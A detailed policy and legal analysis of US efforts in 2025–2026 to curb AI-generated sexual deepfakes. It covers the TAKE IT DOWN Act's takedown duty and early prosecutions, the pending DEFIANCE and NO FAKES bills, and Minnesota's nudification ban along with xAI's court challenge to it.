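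The FTC's guide for businesses recommends steps that the Act does not require. Platforms should give every request a tracking number, tell the requester what they decided, and use hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise later copies. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), a law firm's alert, likewise separates the legal duties in the agency's letters to platforms from its "additional suggestions". A platform that ignores a suggestion has not broken the Act, though it may find it harder to show that its efforts were reasonable.

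Because of a drafting problem, a platform could also argue that Congress meant the removal duty to cover only real images. The Act's criminal provisions mention both intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, but its removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions. The argument is weak, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC treats both as covered.

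### A request from hour 0 to a complaint

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on an image-sharing app where she has no account. The FTC expects platforms to give people without accounts an easy way to request removal. She submits a form with a link to the post, her electronic signature, her email address and a statement that the image is fake and that she never agreed to its publication. The 48-hour removal period starts when the platform receives the form. If she leaves out the link and the platform cannot find the post, the request is probably not valid, and the Act does not require the platform to tell her what is missing.

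By 9 a.m. on Wednesday the platform must have removed the post and made reasonable efforts to find identical copies, including those posted by other users, without her having to report each one. The platform doesn't have to contact the person who posted the image. If the same picture is on another website, she must send that site its own request. She can also use StopNCII.org, a free service that the FTC recommends to victims. The picture never leaves her device. The service makes a fingerprint of it and shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms so that they can block uploads.

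If the post is still up on Wednesday morning, she can report the platform to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The FTC asks her to name the platform, give the location of the image and describe what happened when she asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. She can choose how much to disclose about herself and download a copy of the report. The FTC cannot remove the image itself, but it can investigate the platform and seek penalties. The Act sets no deadline for doing so, and she may wait a long time without knowing whether her report had any effect.

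### The first prosecutions

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in federal court on 7 April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and AI-generated nude images, phone calls and threats of rape. He sent one victim's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father. He also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

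On 8 September the court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had pleaded guilty to two counts of cyberstalking, one of producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and one of publishing digital forgeries of adults, according to Beck's review of the early cases, *Fake Images and Real Victims*. The Act accounts for little of the sentence, because the forgery count carries a maximum of two years and at least 13 of the 15 years are therefore for the other offences. That count could cover only what he published after 19 May 2025, in the last weeks of the harassment.

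Representative María Elvira Salazar, who led the bill in the House, said in *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the conviction proves the Act is working. The conviction shows that prosecutors will use the Act, but they would have had a serious case against Strahler without it. His plea also left the definition of a digital forgery untested. Beck writes that one victim could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and the body did not resemble hers. A defence lawyer might have used that at trial.

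Two later cases depend on the Act alone. On 20 May 2026 the FBI arrested Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. Prosecutors accuse Shannon of publishing at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and Hernandez of publishing about 113 albums of about 50 women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The women include actresses, singers, politicians and, in Hernandez's case, people who are not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

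These cases could test the Act's definitions much better than Strahler's did. Hernandez's albums allegedly contain ordinary pictures that change into nude ones. His lawyers could argue that anyone who views such an item as a whole can see it is fake. If the image depicts a politician, a defendant might also claim that it concerns a public matter. That claim should fail for ordinary pornography, because the public-concern element depends on what the image shows, not on the person's fame.

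In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site to American investigators, who shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges. To issue the warrant, a judge had to find probable cause that the domains were being used for crimes under the Act, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Seizing a domain cuts off a web address but does not delete the files behind it, so the arrest may matter more.

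Beck counted three defendants charged under the Act by July 2026, all accused of publishing on a large scale or of harassing people for months. It is not yet clear whether federal prosecutors will charge someone who posts a single fake of a classmate or former partner.

### The FTC's first months

Before the May deadline, the FTC sent letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple, Discord and the dating company Match Group. It opened the complaint site on 19 May (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the template for the letters, sets out the duties and the penalty. It also makes it hard for recipients to claim ignorance, which matters because the FTC can collect civil penalties for breaking a rule only from a company that knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that its conduct was forbidden.

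On 20 May the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. In its template for these letters, the FTC asks each company to reply within 48 hours with a plan to comply, but states that it has made no formal finding of a violation.

The legal theory works against a site that displays its users' fakes in a public gallery. It is weaker against a tool that only returns a picture to the customer who ordered it, because the removal duty covers images published on the platform. A company that fully obeyed the letter could add a removal form and keep selling fake nudes, because the Act lets the FTC police the images such companies host but gives it no power to ban the ones they make.

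The FTC has announced no lawsuit or penalty against a platform under the Act. In a May blog post, the agency said it was actively investigating violations. Such investigations are usually confidential, so the lack of announced cases does not show that every platform complies. In late September, the agency was still urging victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026).

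The FTC's launch announcements and warning letters contain no figures for requests, removals or missed deadlines, and the Act does not require platforms to publish any. Complaints to the FTC would be a poor substitute because they come only from people who know about its complaint site and leave out everyone whose lawful posts were removed.

### The dispute over removal

Most opposition to the Act concerns the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 20 other organisations were still objecting when the deadline arrived, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which advocates for victims of image abuse, welcomed a federal crime but also thought the removal process was too easy to misuse.

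Critics expect platforms to remove too much, because wrongly keeping an image risks a large penalty and wrongly removing a lawful one risks almost nothing. The Act protects good-faith removals, even of images that turn out to be lawful, as long as the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent. California's AB 2655 created a similar imbalance for election deepfakes.

The Act also does not give the person who posted the image any notice or appeal. Federal copyright law, which has a comparable takedown system, lets users contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires only a signature and a brief statement of good faith from the person requesting removal. Someone could request the removal of an adult performer's consensual videos, and a platform with two days to decide would have little reason to investigate.

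Supporters reply that victims had no dependable way to get images removed and, in Salazar's words, "were told nothing could be done". This is a strong argument for a short deadline, because an image can spread widely while a platform considers whether to act. It does not justify leaving out an appeal, though, because a platform could remove the image first and hear from the poster afterwards. The support of some regulated companies, which the Congressional Research Service mentions, suggests that large platforms can meet the deadline. It is weaker evidence that a small forum run by volunteers can meet the same 48-hour deadline.

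The removal duty also lacks the public-concern test that limits the crime against adults. Publishing a news photograph of prisoners whom guards have stripped naked would not be a crime under the Act if it is a matter of public concern, but a recognisable prisoner could still demand that a social network remove it. The prisoner's wish deserves respect, but the Act's wording gives the platform no basis for weighing it against the photograph's value as evidence. The definition's public-place limit would not exempt the photograph, because the prisoners did not choose to be seen.

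The Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms the Act may cover. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a company that uses it cannot search for copies of a reported image. The company could argue that a private chat is not a "forum", that a message to one person is not published, or that it has reasonably complied by acting on what it can see. Critics fear that companies will weaken encryption instead of relying on these arguments. The Act does not require them to weaken it, but it also does not protect companies that refuse.

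Critics also worry about selective enforcement, since the FTC alone decides which platforms to pursue. Trump added to this concern in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Act covers only intimate images, so he could not lawfully use it to remove ordinary criticism. An administration could still enforce the Act less strictly against platforms it favours, and a victim whose complaint it ignored could not sue the platform under the Act. The FTC sent its May reminders to all the largest social networks, including X, but reminders take far fewer resources than lawsuits.

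### Constitutional and Section 230 questions

No enforcement action so far has required a court to decide whether the Act is constitutional. Strahler pleaded guilty, the domain warrant needed only probable cause, and the FTC's letters imposed no penalty. Cole also reported that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. That reasoning should not help defendants under the Act, which punishes publication and requires an identifiable person.

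The Act's criminal provisions are in a fairly strong constitutional position. The Congressional Research Service says courts could apply strict scrutiny, but the highest courts of six states have upheld comparable laws on intimate images, most of them under that test. The federal offences share the features that saved those laws, such as a demanding mental state and, for adults, an exception for matters of public concern. Those rulings give less support to punishing forgeries, because the case for doing so depends more on harm than on the exposure of something private. They give even less support to the removal duty, which the state laws did not contain. A court could strike down that duty and leave the crimes in place, because the Act has a severability clause.

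Platforms may also invoke Section 230, which does not block federal criminal charges. But an FTC action for penalties is civil, and the Act does not mention Section 230. The FTC would therefore have to argue that Congress made an implied exception, which courts accept reluctantly. It has a good case, since a duty to remove users' posts would have little effect if the platforms it covers were immune from enforcement. California cannot make the same argument for AB 2655, because a state has no power to create exceptions to a federal law.

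## Suing makers and regulating tools: the bills and laws of 2026

At the end of December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave users of the social network X a one-click way to edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Many used it to undress women and girls in photographs. Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to an estimate quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

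The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made, classed roughly 65 percent of the sample as photorealistic and sexualised, and applied that share to the total. A sample of that size gives a reliable percentage, but the figure for children is less reliable because it implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images.

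The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate of 3 million images more than the sampling does. The researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. They did not look at the prompts, so the count includes pictures of invented people and of users who edited their own photographs. Many of the images would fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct.

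That Act also gives the victim no right to sue and creates no offence for the company whose software made the picture. Courts have not settled whether an image that a company's model generates from a user's prompt counts as the user's content under Section 230.

Victims have sued xAI anyway. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists a class action by five children and suits by two Arkansas families. It adds that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses on these and other claims.

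### The DEFIANCE Act

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses a real intimate image of them without consent. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or S. 1837, would extend that private right of action to an "intimate digital forgery", which the bill defines much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a digital forgery. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly:

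- produced the forgery, or possessed it, with intent to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
- produced it without any plan to disclose it, if the maker knew or recklessly disregarded that the person was harmed or was reasonably likely to be

In every case the victim must show that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it. Under the last claim, which goes furthest, a woman could sue a colleague who made a fake nude of her and kept it on his own computer, if he knew that making it was likely to harm her. He would commit no offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The third claim would cover someone who commissions a fake from a stranger online. Someone who merely receives an unsolicited fake would not be liable.

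A victim could choose between a fixed sum and her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The fixed sum would be $150,000, the amount already available for real images. It would be $250,000 if the conduct was related to the defendant's actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of her, or directly caused such an act or attempt by anyone else. To claim profits, she would only need to prove the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant would then have to prove any deductions. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the image and let the victim sue under a pseudonym.

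She would have 10 years to file from when she reasonably discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. A girl who finds a fake of herself at 14 could therefore sue until she is 28.

Under the bill, a forgery still counts as one even if a label, or the website it appears on, makes clear that it is fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves this question open. Congress explains in the bill's findings that labels do not reduce the harm, because the victim still loses control over her likeness. The picture itself must still pass for real, so the bill does not cover crude collages or cartoons. It also does not cover most pictures of people in bikinis, which made up part of the Grok total.

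Defendants would probably challenge the label rule under the First Amendment, because it rests on the same little-tested argument as California's refusal to accept disclaimers. The 2022 law's exception for matters of public concern and its fault requirement would help the bill's defenders.

The bill does not mention companies that supply nudification tools. A victim could argue that xAI "produced" the image, but she would have to prove that the company did so knowingly and that it knew of or recklessly disregarded her lack of consent. That is hard to prove for one image among millions, each made automatically in seconds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, considers the focus on individuals a strength because it gives platforms no new reason to suppress lawful speech, according to Semblen's bill-tracking page, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Senator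 Cynthia Lummis, by contrast, objected in 2024 that an earlier version could bring many lawsuits against platforms that were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes.

The more common difficulty is finding someone to sue. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to testimony that Minnesota cites. Even if the maker is known, a $150,000 judgment against a teenager may be worth very little.

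### Why the House has not voted

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, as it had passed an earlier version in 2024. Garcia wrote in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* that Speaker Mike Johnson already supported it. The House has kept the bill "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee, so House leaders could call a vote directly. They had not done so by 2 December.

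Four people working on the legislation told Politico that Republican leaders were blocking it to deny a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democrat who leads the House version and may run for president in 2028 (Raw Story, *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez has publicly given the same explanation (DeFrank, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, 2026).

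These people want the bill to pass and have a reason to embarrass those holding it up. But no House leader has publicly objected to its contents. Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but confirmed that his committee planned no action on it. Laurel Lee, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, said that Ocasio-Cortez's involvement should not be a barrier to a vote.

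The media personality Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill the same week. The bill will lapse if the House has not passed it when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and win a third Senate vote.

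### The NO FAKES Act

The DEFIANCE Act covers only sexual images. A singer whose cloned voice appears on a song she never recorded has no federal claim designed for that injury and must rely on state publicity laws, which differ widely. The NO FAKES Act would create a national right to authorise any digital replica, meaning a highly realistic computer-made version of a person's voice or likeness in a work they did not perform in. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026.

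The bill introduced in April 2025 would give this right to everyone, famous or not. A living person could license it but not sell it. A licence could last up to 10 years for an adult and five for a minor, and a minor's would end at 18. These limits would keep performers from permanently signing away their voices in an early contract. The right would pass to heirs for 10 years after death. They could renew it for five years at a time while they were actively using it, up to a total of 70 years.

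Someone who knowingly distributes an unauthorised replica would be liable, and so would a company that offers a product primarily designed to make replicas of specific people without permission. A general image or voice generator would usually not meet that test. Statutory damages would start at $5,000 per work, and a victim could instead claim actual losses and the defendant's profits. The exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, but not sexually explicit replicas.

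Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid notice and use digital fingerprints to keep matching copies from being reposted, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require. The bill also classes the new right as intellectual property. Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims, so it would not protect a platform that ignored a notice.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the record labels and the major film studios support the bill, as do YouTube and OpenAI. Its exceptions for documentaries and partly fictionalized biographical works would let the studios make most of the films they want to make.

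The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-speech group FIRE oppose the bill. They argue that platforms would delete anything a celebrity complained about, because filters that match clips cannot identify parody. The bill makes people liable for knowingly false notices, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not, but this would do little for a parodist if the person complaining sincerely believes the clip is unlawful. The objection is strongest against the fingerprinting duty, since a copy that infringes in one setting may be lawful commentary in another.

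Committee amendments may have changed some of these terms. The bill faces the same deadline of 3 January as the DEFIANCE Act.

### California and Minnesota turn to the tools

States have moved faster against the companies that supply the software. California's AB 621, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, widened the state's 2019 law on sexual deepfakes so that victims can also sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids making or sharing them. The law specifically covers businesses that keep a "deepfake pornography service" running, such as web hosts and payment processors. Courts presume that such a business is knowingly helping if it continues to supply the service for 30 days after receiving evidence of what its customer does.

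AB 621 raised the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $50,000, and from $150,000 to $250,000 where the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice. A deepfake pornography service is one whose primary purpose is making such material, a definition that fits a nudification app much better than a general-purpose tool such as Grok. A plaintiff suing over a general-purpose tool would have to prove knowing or reckless help without the presumption.

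Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, and its law is not limited to specialist apps. Legislators passed HF 1606 by a combined 197 votes to 1, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. Three women had told a House committee that a trusted longtime friend used ordinary photographs, including one from a private Facebook account, to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One said she missed two months of work and went into debt.

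The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" images with it or nudifying images on their behalf. Nudifying means generating or altering an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate part absent from the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which protects conventional photo-editing software.

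The depicted person can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The law does not require the company to have known what the user was doing, and it makes no exception for a person who consents.

Because the penalty is counted per use, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion at the maximum of $500,000 each, TechSpot reported. At the estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok's users worldwide passed 100,000 in under nine hours. Only some of those images would have met Minnesota's definition, only some had any link to the state, and a judge could impose less than the maximum. Even at one percent of the maximum, 100,000 prohibited images would cost $500 million.

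### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota may legitimately prohibit the spread of fake nudes of real people without their consent. Its complaint is that the law covers far more than that.

Much of the dispute concerns the meaning of "intimate part". HF 1606 uses the definition in Minnesota's sexual assault law, which includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast "of a human being", not just of a woman. xAI argues that the ban therefore covers images of shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of its examples, described by Gizmodo, shows the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

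Minnesota replies that satire is exempt because no reasonable person would take it as fact. That reading of the definition is too generous, because the test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. A viewer can know that two governors never wrestled and still believe that the bare chests in the image are theirs. The state weakened its position further by arguing that the ban properly covers using software to show a fully clothed man in a Speedo. It also suggested that a satirist who wants a shirtless strongman could make one in Photoshop, which would limit such satire to people with the skill to produce it.

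xAI also objects that the law bans images a person has agreed to. The state answers that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph. It compares the ban to federal copyright law, which forbids software that breaks the locks on DVDs even when a teacher wants a clip for a lesson.

The level of scrutiny may decide the case. Minnesota argues that its law regulates what a product can do, which is conduct, and so should face the more lenient test for content-neutral laws. But nobody can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at the picture it produced, which suggests the law does depend on content. If judges apply strict scrutiny, xAI will point to milder options such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own 2023 ban on sharing sexual deepfakes, much as the creators did in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

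The state has a better answer to that point than California had. Laws against sharing such images work only after someone finds one and, for a prosecution, identifies the culprit. xAI's own figures for 2026 show 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children while those laws were in force, which suggests that they contain the problem poorly. xAI also concedes that it can switch off the relevant editing feature selectively.

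Minnesota also has a procedural advantage. Because xAI wants the whole law struck down, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, such as its application to sexual images of children. The state argues that xAI cannot meet that burden with a few pictures of politicians. It adds that xAI cannot speak for users who want to nudify people, since the company bans them. But xAI is defending swimwear and satirical images near the edge of the law's definition, and it shares its users' interest in those.

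### The injunction of October 2026

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing to ask (Frank, 2026, *Order*). On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction. He found no irreparable harm, again citing the delay, and held that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Days later he also declined to suspend the law during an appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

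The Eighth Circuit granted that suspension on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had counted a 16-month delay against a state legislator who challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law. xAI's delay was much shorter and its possible penalties much larger, which may explain why the court treated it differently. Without reasons, the order is weak evidence of how the judges will rule on free speech, and no decision on the appeal has been reported.

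MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) described the whole law as on hold, but the effect may be narrower. xAI had asked the trial court to bar enforcement against itself, and the only defendant is the attorney general. Other companies cannot safely assume that the order protects them, and a victim who sued xAI in a Minnesota court could argue that the order does not bind her. Before the order, xAI had told the trial court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, according to MPR News (2026).

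### Federal moves to override state AI laws

Congress could make the Minnesota case irrelevant by overriding state AI laws. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and White House advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a general override.

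The order tells the drafters to leave state child-safety laws alone. Such an exception would protect AB 621 and HF 1606 where the victim is a child, but both laws also cover adults, and most of the women who testified for the Minnesota law were victims as adults. Whether the protections for adults survived would depend on how Congress worded the override. A ban on AI products such as HF 1606 looks more likely to be overridden than a law against sharing fake nudes, which applies whatever software made them. The DEFIANCE Act, by contrast, expressly lets states keep laws that protect victims at least as well as it does.
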